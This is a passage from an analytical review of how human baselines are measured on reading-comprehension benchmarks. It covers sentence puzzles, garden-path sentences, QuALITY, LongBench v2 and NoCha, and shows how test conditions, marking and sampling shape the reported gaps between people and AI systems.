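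### The same questions without looking back

Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, repeated the test in a preregistered study with 120 new people from Prolific. Half saw the text and question together, as before. The other half read the text first and could not return to it when they got the question. The journal version, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans*, added results for GPT-5 from December 2025.

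| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| o1-mini and GPT-5 | 100 |
| People, text in view (original study) | 90 |
| People, text in view (new study) | 85.2 |
| GPT-4, one-word answers | 81 |
| Falcon, one-word answers | 76 |
| People, no rereading (new study) | 73.0 |

People would score 73% on yes/no questions if they knew 46% of the answers and guessed the rest. The same calculation puts the share of known answers at 70% for people who could reread in the new study.

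Falcon's lead over the people who couldn't reread is too small to be meaningful. A score of 76% on 40 questions has a standard error of nearly 7 points, and GPT-4's 8-point lead is only slightly larger than its standard error. Because people and models answered the same questions, the real uncertainty about the gaps is probably somewhat smaller. The 12-point difference between the two groups of people is much more certain.

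The two scores for people with the text in view also differ, by almost 5 points. Rakshit and colleagues attribute this to two very easy attention checks, such as whether a red door is red, which they say the original study counted in its average. Dentella and colleagues say they left the checks out. Even if the average had included them, removing them would lower it only from 90% to about 89.5%, because they made up only 5% of the trials. Practice might explain more of the difference, since the original participants saw every question three times and the new ones saw each only once.

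### Kisses that might be returned

Some human errors come from assuming more than the sentence states, not from misunderstanding it. In 40% of the questions, the verb describes something people often do to each other, such as kissing, hugging or greeting. If Molly kissed Donna, a reader may assume that Donna kissed her back, which counts as a mistake under the answer key. Dentella and colleagues noticed that some people might read "kiss" this way.

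Rakshit and colleagues found that people made more errors on these verbs in all three sets of human answers. Their regression coefficients imply that the odds of a wrong answer were about 2.7 times as high as on other questions when people couldn't reread, and about 5.3 times as high when they could. The larger ratio with rereading makes sense, because rereading helps people who have forgotten who kissed whom but not people who assume that kisses are usually returned.

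Bard and Gemini, the weakest models, also did worse on reciprocal verbs. Llama 2 was less confident on them, judging by the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". Dentella and colleagues described the models' errors as distinctly non-human, citing Gemini's failure to say whether Franck had been read to, partly because it had no information about what John was reading. That answer is odd, but a few odd answers don't show that most of the errors were like it. The shared trouble with reciprocal verbs is better evidence of what the errors were like, though Rakshit and colleagues report it for only three of the models.

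They also challenged the original marking of the models' longer answers. When asked whether Andrew was laughed at, for example, Falcon correctly answered that yes, Molly had laughed at him, but the original study marked this wrong. In a second survey, 350 people judged all 840 longer answers. At least 80% of the judges accepted 191 answers that the original study had rejected, and at least 80% rejected 54 that it had accepted. Using these verdicts would raise the models' average on longer answers by about 16 points. On 38% of the answers, however, fewer than 80% of the judges agreed on a verdict.

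A third argument concerns Llama 2 alone. Rakshit and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" after each question, and the correct word was more probable on all 40. This suggests the model had more of the information it needed than its written answers showed. But there is no equivalent measure for people, so this perfect score can't be compared with a human baseline.

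### Which condition is fairer?

Rakshit and colleagues prefer the score without rereading. They argue that people normally take in language in order, with no chance to replay it, and go back over a text only when they haven't understood it. They regard answering with the option to look back as problem-solving, because it becomes a search for the answer. They also point out that some language models are good at predicting how long people spend on each word when the words appear one at a time.

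The first argument fits speech better than reading. The paper calls these texts "quite challenging", with their many names and missing commas, and ordinary readers would look back when reading texts like that. People who can't reread must also remember who did what to whom among up to five people, so the 73% partly measures memory. The second argument is about how hard each word is to predict, which has little to do with whether readers can look back at the text when they answer the question.

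A model's situation is closer to having the text in view, since its whole input stays available while it answers, as Rakshit and colleagues acknowledge. But the match isn't exact. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) explains that this type of model computes its internal representation of each word once, when the word arrives, and does not revise it afterwards. If the question comes after the text, the model can use those representations but can't recompute them with the question in mind, a bit like a person working from complete notes taken before hearing the question. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, can come closer to rereading by copying the text out again.

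Which human score to use depends on the comparison. Someone deciding whether a model could replace a person who reads documents should use the score with the text in view, because that person would have the document. The score without rereading is more relevant to how well people follow speech. To compare models with listeners, researchers would also have to restrict what the models can look back at, and neither study did that.

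Whether GPT-4 and Falcon did better than people depends on whether people could reread the sentences, but rereading makes no difference to the comparison for o1-mini and GPT-5, which made no errors. The original questions are available online, so the newer models may have seen them in training. Rakshit and colleagues wrote new sentences for a separate grammar test to avoid this problem, but seem to have used the original 40 questions here. Still, the questions are simple enough that a reasoning model could plausibly get them all right without having seen them.

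### Later work by the original team

Dentella and colleagues do not seem to have replied to this criticism in print, though Rakshit and colleagues thank one of them, Evelina Leivada, for discussion. In an earlier dispute about grammar tests, Leivada, Günther and Dentella argued in *Reply to Hu et al* (2024) that holding people and models to different standards overestimates AI. The same objection applies to comparing people who can no longer see the text with models that still have access to it.

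Leivada and Günther have since worked on a different test with Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 25 models, including GPT-5, with 313 people in four languages. Participants could see the text while they answered. In one question, Mary has said that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and the lawn has not been mowed. Did Paul get €50? Strictly, Mary's promise leaves this open, because he could have been paid for something else. The expected answer is no, since people usually take such a promise to mean "only if".

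People generally drew these inferences. The models were accurate on literal meaning but, as a group, did not draw the inferences as people do. Morosi and colleagues concluded that human-like reasoning is still emerging in the models.

In the first study, readers lose points for going beyond the text, for example by assuming that a kiss was returned, but in the second they must go beyond it to answer the key questions about promises correctly. A strictly literal reader would therefore get a perfect score on the first and do badly on part of the second, and could look better or worse than people depending on the answer key.

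### Sentences that mislead the reader

The texts in both studies were short, and their grammar was fairly simple. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) used sentences that linguists know to be hard. It appeared in the proceedings of the ACL, a leading language-processing conference, in July 2026. Four of its seven structures are garden-path sentences, which invite a wrong reading that the reader later has to give up. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer at first seems to be what the man hunted, until "ran" shows that it starts a new clause. Readers are asked whether the man hunted the deer, and the answer recorded as correct is no.

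People saw the sentence one word at a time, for half a second each, and had five seconds to answer. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer. Each person answered only one question after two practice items, so they could not learn from earlier sentences. The models' input contained the whole sentence and a few worked examples with easier grammar.

OpenAI's reasoning models let users choose how much effort the model spends thinking before it answers. The table shows GPT-5 at low and high effort. The high-effort scores are the low-effort scores plus the reported gains.

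| Example sentence | People | GPT-5, low | GPT-5, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Garden-path** | | | |
| "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." | 13.3 | 32 | 87 |
| "The complex houses married soldiers." | 18.5 | 45 | 81 |
| "The policeman saw the lights were off." | 29.7 | 45 | 92 |
| "The chef hired last month worked overtime." | 41.7 | 65 | 94 |
| **Other structures** | | | |
| "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored." | 28.0 | 83 | 82 |
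| "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat." | 32.3 | 98 | 98 |
| "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain." | 36.9 | 100 | 99 |

At low effort, GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on garden-path sentences and 93.7% on the three other structures. People averaged 25.8% and 32.4% on the same sentences, so GPT-5 led by 21 points on garden-path sentences and by 61 on the rest. At high effort, its garden-path average rose to about 88%, which removed most of the difference between the two kinds of sentence.

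People scored well below 50% on yes/no questions, so they were not guessing. Most gave the answer that the misleading reading suggests, but the grammar is only part of the reason. Amouyal and colleagues also tested easier versions of each sentence, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted." For this structure, people scored only 19.1% on the easier versions, against 13.3% on the hard ones. So most people thought that the man had hunted the deer even when the grammar didn't mislead them. That is reasonable, since the sentence doesn't say what else he could have been hunting. As with the kisses, marking a natural inference as a mistake lowers the human baseline.

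Nobody seems to have tested people on these sentences with the text in view. Rereading would probably help with the most complicated ones, such as the one about the teacher and the student, where the main difficulty is keeping track of the people. It would probably help less with the one about the hunter and the deer.

### Which questions people and models miss

A model's average score can be fairly close to people's even when its pattern of errors is different. Gemma-1B, a very small Google model, averaged 40% on garden-path sentences, which was closer to people's 25.8% than GPT-5's average at low effort. But Gemma-1B scored between 38% and 43% on all four types of sentence, whereas people ranged from 13% to 42%, so there was no sign that the same types were harder for it.

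Amouyal and colleagues compared the patterns in two ways. First, they ranked the seven structures by difficulty for people and for each model, and measured how well the rankings agreed with Spearman's rank correlation:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of structures. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For GPT-5 at low effort, the squared differences add up to 17.5, which gives 1 − 105/336, or about 0.69. Much of the disagreement comes from sentences like the one about the hired chef, which were the easiest for people but fourth hardest for GPT-5. The highest correlation was 0.93, for OpenAI's o4-mini, the value that would result if the two rankings differed only by two swapped pairs of neighbours.

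Correlations generally rose with model size, so the structures that were hard for larger models were increasingly the ones that were hard for people, even as the models' scores moved away from people's. The figure of 0.93 calls for some caution because it is based on seven structures and is the best result among 31 models.

Second, they checked whether each model did worse on the hard version of a sentence than on the easy one, as people do. Mid-sized models usually did. Very weak models did badly on both versions, and very strong ones did well on both. A model can therefore lack the human pattern because it reads too poorly or because it makes few mistakes, and its scores are needed to tell which.

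The same error can also have different causes in people and in models. People who have just read a garden-path sentence are slightly more likely to give the next verb an object, as if the abandoned reading still influenced them. Ding tested 24 open models and found a similar effect, about three quarters as strong as after a sentence in which the noun really was the object. When Ding replaced the models' stored representations of the misread noun, almost all of the effect disappeared in the two largest models tested this way. So in these models the cause is a representation computed before the correction and never updated, which may not be what happens in people. Ding also found that the original human experiment gives the opposite result in models unless the researcher controls for punctuation, so even a well-known human test may need changes before researchers can use it to compare people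 and models.

A model's errors sometimes depend on whom it is told to imitate. Rakshit and colleagues asked 120 people to rate seven difficult sentences for grammar, and on six of them people disagreed with the linguists' verdicts that Dentella and colleagues had used as the answer key. People found "More people have been to Russia than I have" fairly acceptable, although it makes no sense as a comparison. GPT-4o's ratings of new sentences of the same types correlated with people's at 0.60, and at 0.89 when the prompt told it to answer as a linguist who studies everyday usage. When the prompt described an expert in formal syntax, the model agreed with the linguists' verdicts on five of the seven. Seven sentences is a small sample, but the result suggests that agreeing with people and agreeing with the answer key are different goals, and that a model may be able to do either.

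There seem to be no published results on these garden-path sentences for the leading models of late 2026, which are far stronger than GPT-5. GPT-5 already gets nearly nine in ten right at high effort, so newer models may make too few errors to compare with people's.

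## Long documents: human scores under a time limit

People can reread a single sentence in seconds, but when a test uses long documents, reading takes up most of the time. At 250 words a minute, an ordinary adult pace, a novel of 100,000 words takes more than six and a half hours. At the $9 an hour that SQuAD's workers earned, paying one person just to read the novel would cost about $60.

To measure human performance on long documents, benchmark designers limit people's time, test them on a small sample, or hire people who have already read the text. Human scores differ widely as a result. Careful readers of short stories and articles scored 93.5% on QuALITY, hurried reviewers scored 53.7% on LongBench v2, and people who knew the novels scored 97.4% on NoCha. Models have since overtaken people most clearly on LongBench v2, where people had the least time relative to the length of the text.

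### QuALITY: an hour or forty seconds

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) used stories and articles of about 1,500 to 6,000 words. Freelance writers read each text in full and wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about it. Two groups of crowd workers then answered the questions under very different conditions.

The careful group had no time limit and took 50 to 60 minutes to read the text and answer 20 questions about it. They earned about $16 an hour, more than half of it in bonuses for agreeing with the majority. Their answers, combined with the writer's, became the answer key.

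The quick group read the question and options first, then pressed a button to reveal the text. They had 40 seconds to skim it or search for keywords before it disappeared, and five more seconds to choose. Five people answered each question this way. The "hard" subset contains the 3,360 questions, out of 6,737, that most of the five got wrong.

For the human baseline, three new workers answered each of 367 questions on 20 texts without a time limit. Their majority answers were correct on 93.5% of the questions overall, 89.1% of the hard ones and 97.0% of the rest. The standard error of the overall score is about 1.3 points. Even this small sample took about 60 sittings of nearly an hour each.

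The quick group earned 20 cents per correct answer and averaged $1.03 for ten questions, so they got about five right. One of the ten was a check question that was probably easier than the others.

The best system in 2021 scored 55.4%, which is 38 points behind the careful readers but about level with the quick ones. It also worked under a similar restriction, since a search program gave it only about 300 words of each text. It scored 43.3% without seeing the text, against 25% for guessing, so the excerpts added only 12 points.

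The hard subset partly reflects luck. If hurried readers had a 50% chance of answering every question correctly, chance alone would lead a majority of five readers to miss about half of the questions, which would then be labelled hard. The label does carry some information, because careful readers and systems also did worse on these questions, but it mainly identifies answers that are difficult to find quickly. Careful readers judged that 26.1% of the hard questions needed at least a third of the text, only slightly more than the 21.7% of easy ones.

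Pang and colleagues argued that finding the right excerpts isn't enough, because their best system scored only 78.3%, 15 points below people, even when they used the correct answer as the search query. *L-Eval* (2023), a collection of long-text tests that reused 202 of the questions, reported instead that most of them could be solved by extracting paragraphs. Both findings could be right if the 2021 systems misread the paragraphs they were given.

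QuALITY's published human score mostly reflects attention and understanding, since people had as long as they wanted. Better conditions could raise the score by at most 6.5 points. A single careful reader would probably score lower, because the published score comes from a vote of three people, which corrects some individual mistakes. With the 40-second limit, people score about 40 points lower.

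### LongBench v2: fifteen minutes with a book

Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *LongBench v2*, collected 503 multiple-choice questions about much longer material, including novels, financial reports, code and chat histories. The median document has 54,000 words. They recruited 97 people, mostly students at leading universities, who wrote questions about documents they had read or used. Each question then went through two checks:

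1. Three language models tried to answer it. If all three were right, the writer had to revise it.
2. One of 24 reviewers, chosen from the same group for their subject and year of study, tried to answer it with the help of search tools. If the reviewer was right within three minutes, the writer had to revise it. After 15 minutes, the reviewer could answer "I don't know".

The human baseline of 53.7% also comes from the reviewers' answers. The paper's conclusion gives 50.1%, but that is GPT-4o's score. The breakdown by difficulty confirms 53.7%, since people correctly answered all 192 easy questions and 25.1% of the 311 hard ones, for a total of 270 out of 503.

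Both subset scores result from how the questions were sorted, which depended partly on whether people could answer them. According to the paper, a question is hard if at least two of the three models failed it and the reviewer could not solve it within ten minutes. All other questions are easy, which should include some that the models solved and the reviewer missed. A footnote on the official LongBench v2 leaderboard gives a different reason for the 100%, that the easy subset contains only questions that people answered correctly within ten minutes.

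| | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 53.7 | 100 | 25.1 |
| o1-preview, 2024 | 57.7 | 66.8 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 63.3 | 75.0 | 56.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to score 25 points below people on easy questions and 31 points above them on hard ones. Neither gap is evidence about reading ability, and only the overall scores are worth comparing.

The checks affected the overall score too. Reviewers' quickest correct answers disappeared from it, because those questions went back for revision. Bai and colleagues report that reviewers rejected 7% of submissions as too easy and 8% for other faults, so 85% passed. If the easy ones had stayed in, the human score would have been roughly

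(0.85 × 53.7 + 7) / 0.92 = 57.2

which is almost exactly o1-preview's 57.7%. Models would have gained something as well, since some of the restored questions would have been easy for them. The first check worked in the opposite direction, by removing questions that models could answer. GPT-4o mini, one of the three models used for it, later scored 29.3%, barely above guessing.

Bai and colleagues reported a 4-point lead for o1-preview, but the standard error of the gap is about 3 points. The reviewers also answered "I don't know" to 8% of the questions, and guessing on those would have added 2 points to their score. So o1-preview and the reviewers performed about equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead of 9.6 points is about three standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance.

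Time is the main limit on the human score. Someone reading at 250 words a minute gets through 3,750 words in 15 minutes, or 7% of the median document, so reviewers had to search for the relevant parts and could not be sure they had found them all.

But the 15-minute limit stopped few reviewers. If they had eventually answered every "I don't know" question correctly, their score would have risen only to 61.7%, still below Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The other 38% of their answers were wrong, and they usually answered well before the time was up. On questions that compare several academic papers or textbooks, their median time was 6.1 minutes and their score was 22%, worse than guessing. Reviewers earned a flat 25 yuan (about $3.50) per question, so they had little reason to spend three hours on a document.

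A better test would be to pay people to read the whole document, but nobody seems to have done this for LongBench v2. Bai and colleagues checked 70 questions and found 68 completely correct, so a perfect reader could score about 97%. Careful readers would probably score far above 54%, and perhaps above Gemini 2.5 Pro, though some questions may be hard no matter how long people spend on them.

### NoCha: people who had already read the novel

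In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) avoided paying for reading time by hiring people who had recently read novels for their own reasons. These readers wrote pairs of statements about the plot, one true and one false. The dataset, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs about 67 books. Four of the books are classics, and the other 63 came out in 2023 or 2024, so models were unlikely to have seen much about them in training.

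An example on the NoCha website comes from Robert Jackson Bennett's fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true statement is that a character named Nusis cannot work out which portal a certain key opens, and the false one is that she can. She can't because the key is actually a cure for poisoning. The statements differ in only a few words, so a model can't tell them apart by style.

The books average 98,500 words, so reading all 67 once would take about 440 hours. At $18 an hour, the bottom of the writers' pay range, that would cost about $7,900, more than twice the $3,330 spent on the whole dataset.

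To measure human performance, Karpinska and colleagues found one new reader for each of six books and had them judge 152 statements in total. The readers agreed with the people who wrote the statements on 148, or 97.4%. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 55.8%, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. A model gets credit only if it judges both statements in a pair correctly, so guessing would score 25%, while the human score counts single statements, where guessing would score 50%.

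If the 152 statements formed 76 complete pairs, the four human mistakes would fall in two to four of them. People would then have judged both statements correctly in 95% to 97% of pairs, about 40 points ahead of GPT-4o. GPT-4o got both statements right in 55.8% of pairs and at most one right in the others, so its accuracy on single statements was between 55.8% and 77.9%. People were therefore at least 19 points ahead on either scale.

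GPT-4o struggled partly because it had trouble connecting information from different parts of a book. Readers who examined 121 of the pairs judged that 47.9% required reasoning over the whole book and 12.4% required only a sentence or two. Commercial models averaged 41.6% on the whole-book pairs and 59.8% on those that needed only a sentence or two. GPT-4o could also take in only 128,000 tokens at a time, so Karpinska and colleagues tested it on the 617 pairs whose books fit within that limit.

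People in this design had effectively unlimited time to read, so their scores depended on how well they remembered and understood the book. Perfect recall could add at most 2.6 points on single statements, so it would barely change the gap. Scores were high partly because the question writers had finished the novel and wrote about events that stuck with them, which other readers are likely to remember too. The group was also small, with six readers, and people who choose to read a book are probably more attentive than people assigned to it.

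### Three minutes to read, then no text

NoCha's readers knew their books well. In experiments for *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (May 2026) showed that people forget much more of a text that is new to them. The team wanted to make models forget as people do, so that a model could stand in for a student when someone tests teaching material.

In one experiment, 100 people each read a made-up biography for three minutes, then answered ten multiple-choice questions about it from memory. Each biography had four versions: one in plain language, one in harder language, one that repeated the key facts, and one padded with irrelevant details. The paper shows these people's accuracy only in a chart. But another 50 people took a very similar test on 600-word passages adapted from Wikipedia and averaged 7.08 out of ten. They also averaged 7.96 out of ten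 on questions about the order of events in a short story.

Nine language models took the same two tests. With the text in view, all of them got nearly every factual question right, including Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. Telling them to imitate a person with limited memory made almost no difference to these scores.

Wang and colleagues then restricted the models themselves. A model read the passage and could save notes in four slots, a limit based on an estimate that people can hold about four chunks of information in mind at once. It then answered from the notes alone.

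| Who answered (out of 10) | Facts | Order of events |
|---|---|---|
| People, from memory | 7.08 | 7.96 |
| GPT-5.4, text in view | 10.00 | 9.80 |
| GPT-5.4, four notes | 9.54 | 8.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, four notes | 10.00 | 9.52 |
| Llama 3 8B, four notes | 7.56 | 6.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, four notes | 4.92 | 5.72 |

GPT-5.4 led people by 29 percentage points on facts with the text in view and by 25 with four notes. Llama 3.3 70B went from 29 points ahead to 22 points behind. The result therefore depends on how well a model takes notes, which has little to do with whether it understood the passage.

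The four slots only loosely match human memory. The model had instructions to keep each note to one small bundle of information, but nothing enforced this, and a few dense sentences in each slot can hold most of the answers to ten questions. Claude Opus 4.6 lost no accuracy on the factual questions. People also could not take notes. At 250 words a minute, 600 words take nearly two and a half minutes, so they had time for little more than one reading.

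No group kept the text, so the experiment can't show how much of the 29 points was due to forgetting. Forgetting probably accounts for most of it, because the passages were short and plain. In the study of single sentences, people had far less to remember, and letting them look back still raised their score by 12 points.

The models' mistakes also differed from people's. For pairs of biographies, the researchers checked whether a model and the human readers did better on the same one. The best model, Llama 3 8B with four notes, agreed with people about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 100 readers spread over 40 documents, only two or three people read each one, so the human ranking is quite uncertain.

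### Scores in 2026

Models have clearly passed the published human score on LongBench v2. Gemini 2.5 Pro still leads the official leaderboard, whose newest models date from July 2025. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (August 2026) reports 62.2% for a newer Korean model, 8.5 points above the human score. It also reports 63.9% on the 416 questions that remain after excluding 87 with Chinese characters.

Those 87 items conflict with Bai and colleagues' description of all the test data as English. Leaving them out removes 40% of the questions on code and a third of those on tables and other structured data. The human score of 53.7% covers all 503 questions, and the 87 items may have been easier for reviewers who read Chinese, so a fair comparison on the remaining 416 would need a new human score.

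The leading models of late 2026 don't seem to have widely reported scores on QuALITY or NoCha. Researchers still use QuALITY, for example in *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (2026), which tests a system for answering questions about long stories. The 38-point gap between people and earlier models on QuALITY has probably closed or nearly closed, because current models are far stronger and process the whole text at once.

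The gap on NoCha has probably narrowed a lot too, but a high score on the original books would be hard to interpret. Models may since have trained on those 2023 and 2024 novels, or on reviews or summaries of them. Karpinska and colleagues expected this, so they kept most of the dataset private and promised to add new books, which would need new readers each time.

*LongSocialBench* (October 2026), a newer benchmark of multiple-choice questions about long online discussions, avoids several of these problems by giving people and models the same material. Five graduate students who had not worked on the benchmark answered 150 of the questions, with the full thread, its reply structure and the four options in front of them. They averaged 72.4%, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 66.7% when told to reason step by step.

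People were therefore ahead by 5.7 points, but their score covers only the sample, while the model's covers the whole benchmark. The choice of questions alone gives the human score a standard error of up to 3.7 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which may already have closed the gap.

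## What the cases share and how to read a gap

In all eight cases, researchers had to decide who would take the test, under what conditions, and how to combine and mark their answers. The table compares these choices with an ideal in which one careful reader has enough time and practice and is marked exactly as a system is. An arrow shows whether a choice tends to push the human score above (↑) or below (↓) what that reader would get.

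| Case | Who the people were | How answers were pooled | Test conditions | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, 2016 | Crowd workers | Not pooled | 24 seconds per question, no feedback ↓ | Exact match and F1, with one reference fewer than systems ↓ |
| SQuAD retest, 2020 | The researchers themselves ↑ | No vote reported | 500 practice questions | F1 |
| RACE | Crowd workers | Average of individuals | Modest pay for long passages ↓ | Accuracy, with some faulty answers in the key ↓ |
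| Natural Questions | About 50 annotators | Not pooled, or 20 people pooled ↑ | 80 seconds for a whole web page ↓ | Same answer as one of five annotators ↓ |
| SuperGLUE (BoolQ) | Best half of the crowd workers in training ↑ | Vote of five ↑ | At most 30 practice questions ↓ | Accuracy on 100 questions |
| ASQA | Trained or untrained annotators | No vote reported | Answers supplied ↑, or question only | Word overlap and an automatic reader ↓ |
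| Single sentences | Paid online volunteers | Average of individuals | Text in view, or hidden ↓ | Yes/no, with some natural inferences marked wrong ↓ |
| LongBench v2 | Mostly students at leading universities | One reviewer per question | 15 minutes at most, flat pay ↓ | Accuracy, without the questions reviewers solved fastest ↓ |

Most of the arrows point down, so a published human score is more likely to understate careful reading than to overstate it. The main exceptions are votes, selected workers and help with the answers. The arrows don't show the size of each effect, which varies a lot. Hiding the text lowered readers' scores by 12 points on single sentences, while the faulty answers in RACE's key can lower a perfect reader's score by about 4 to 5.

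### Splitting a gap into parts

The difference between a system's score and a human score has four parts:

gap = difference in understanding + difference in marking + difference in effort and conditions + sampling error

Marking contributes to the gap when equally good answers earn a person and a system different scores, as with SQuAD's missing reference. Effort and conditions include pay, time, practice and access to the text. Sampling error comes from which questions and readers happened to be chosen. Researchers can't divide a single gap into these parts, because many combinations add up to the same number. They have to change one thing and measure again.

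When a benchmark has two human scores, some of this work is already done:

gap to human score A = gap to human score B + (score B − score A)

| System and test | Gap to one human score | Due to the change of human score | Gap to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet on SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | +3.9 against crowd workers | +3.9 | 0.0 against practised readers |
| GPT-4 on single sentences | +8.0 against people without the text | +12.2 | −4.2 against people with the text |
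| T5 with search on ASQA | −28.1 against people given the answers | −19.5 | −8.6 against people given only the question |

The last column is closer to a difference in understanding, but it still reflects sampling error and differences in marking. GPT-4's 4.2-point deficit comes from only 40 questions. The 8.6-point gap on ASQA depends on automatic marking, and human judges found a much wider gap between the same two sets of answerers. The change of human score can also have several causes, as with XLNet's 3.9 points, which reflect practice, care and possibly an extra reference answer.

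Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical model of human labels. They treat each label as the true answer plus an error, and split the error into item difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies, and situational noise such as tiredness. One of their examples of situational noise is an annotator who correctly marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true and later marks it as false, despite clearly knowing the answer. Their model also allows for tasks on which the true answer may differ between annotators. They found evidence for every component of the model in a dataset where annotators judged whether one statement follows from another.

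In these terms, a vote removes most situational noise and many individual quirks, but little of the item difficulty. The model also helps explain why a tired or distracted crowd lowers the human baseline. Slips on a right-or-wrong test mostly don't cancel, because they turn right answers into wrong ones far more often than the reverse, whereas the errors do cancel if someone estimates their television viewing twice, once too high and once too low.

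The largest part of the gap differs from case to case. On SuperGLUE it is sampling error, since the lead on BoolQ depends on 100 questions that people answered. On Natural Questions it is marking, since experts accepted about half of the annotators' long answers that the marking rule had rejected. Marking also explains much of the 2018 tie on SQuAD, when systems matched people on exact match but still trailed on F1. On ASQA, the material people received and the choice of marker each moved the gap by about 20 points.

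Effort and conditions dominate on RACE, single sentences and LongBench v2, although the LongBench v2 reviewers seldom used all their time.

Understanding probably accounts for the largest part of the gap in the 2020 retest of SQuAD. XLNet tied with practised readers on Wikipedia but trailed them by 10.4 points on Amazon reviews. "Understanding" here loosely covers anything that made the system worse on an unfamiliar kind of text. Many early gaps also belong in this category, including the one between people and the logistic regression of 2016.

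### Scores that are too low, and scores that describe nobody

The SQuAD and RACE crowd scores understate how well careful readers do. A better-run test would produce a higher score, as it did on SQuAD. The super-annotator on Natural Questions has a different problem, because it represents a pool of 20 people, and even better recruiting would not find one person who could match it.

When the human score is too low, a negative gap is convincing, since a better human score would only widen it, but a positive gap is doubtful until somebody tests careful readers. When the human score comes from a pool of annotators, a system that beats it has very probably beaten a typical individual under the same marking rule, while a system that falls below it may or may not have. ReflectionNet, for example, trailed the super-annotator on long answers but beat a single annotator.

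RACE's audited ceiling also describes nobody, so it can't show whether a system reads better than a person.

### Where charts put the human line

Charts of AI progress often combine many benchmarks by rescaling each one against its human score. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, published a widely copied example, with the first systems at −1 and people at 0. An update by Kiela and three others, Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), gives the formula:

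position = (score − human score) / |starting score − human score|

The starting score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark, which for SQuAD is the logistic regression's F1 of 51.0. The table shows where XLNet's 95.1 falls on the chart for each of three human scores. The last column gives the model's score as a percentage of the human score, the simpler scale used by the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field.

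| Human score | Position on the Kiela scale | Percentage of the human score |
|---|---|---|
| 86.8 (2016 paper) | 23% past the human line | 110% |
| 91.2 (leaderboard) | 10% past the line | 104% |
| 95.1 (practised readers) | On the line | 100% |

For the top row, the calculation is (95.1 − 86.8) / (86.8 − 51.0) = 8.3 / 35.8, or 0.23. The 51.0 and 86.8 come from the version 1.0 test set, the 91.2 and XLNet's score come from version 1.1, and the practised readers answered development questions. Because the sources differ, these figures show how sensitive the chart is but aren't exact positions.

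The starting score matters too, because a strong first system makes every later lead look bigger. A neural network had already reached 70.3 by the time the SQuAD paper came out. If the chart started there, XLNet's score and the human baseline of 86.8 would be unchanged, but XLNet's lead would equal 50% of the distance from the starting score to the baseline.

Contextual AI doesn't specify which SQuAD human score it used, and neither does Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024), which reuses Contextual AI's data. Our World in Data also renames SQuAD 1.1 "Reading comprehension" and SQuAD 2.0 "Reading comprehension with unanswerable questions". Kiela and colleagues had warned in 2021 that systems were superhuman only by the "narrow criteria used to define human performance", a caution that a line labelled "Reading comprehension"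 doesn't convey.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) reports that AI passed people at "basic reading comprehension", meaning SQuAD 1.1, in 2017. Systems passed the 2016 paper's human scores in July and November 2017, but none reached the leaderboard's human score on either measure until January 2018. The index therefore probably used the paper's lower baseline, although it may instead have dated the entries differently.

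Its chart uses a single line for human performance on nine benchmarks. On SQuAD 1.1 that line is the score of one crowd worker, on SQuAD 2.0 it is the score from a vote of about five workers, and on SuperGLUE it is an average of both kinds of score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) dropped SQuAD 1.1 from the chart but kept SQuAD 2.0 as "medium-level reading comprehension". It also discusses the weaknesses of benchmarks at some length and cites a review that found between 2% and 42% of questions invalid on nine widely used tests.

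The 2024 edition led the journal *Nature* to run the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks". The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell objected in a post that takes the headline as its title, *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024). She argued that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability, and gave four reasons:

- The system may have seen the test questions in training.
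- It may have seen very similar questions and be relying on their patterns.
- It may use shortcuts. One system that classified photographs of skin cancer relied partly on whether the picture contained a ruler.
- A machine's benchmark score may not predict its performance in the real world as a person's score does.

The evidence on SQuAD supports some of these reasons better than others. The 2020 retest counts against leaked questions as a cause of the early progress. The 2017 test with misleading sentences supports the point about shortcuts, and the drop on Amazon reviews supports the fourth reason. Leaked questions have become a more serious problem since then because language models are now trained on much of the web.

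All four reasons concern the machine's score and would apply even if the human baseline were set correctly. An incorrect baseline is a separate problem, and it would make the comparison misleading even if the machine used no shortcuts. Mitchell called for evaluations that control for shortcuts and vary the form of the questions, which would not change the human baseline.

### What researchers should report about the people

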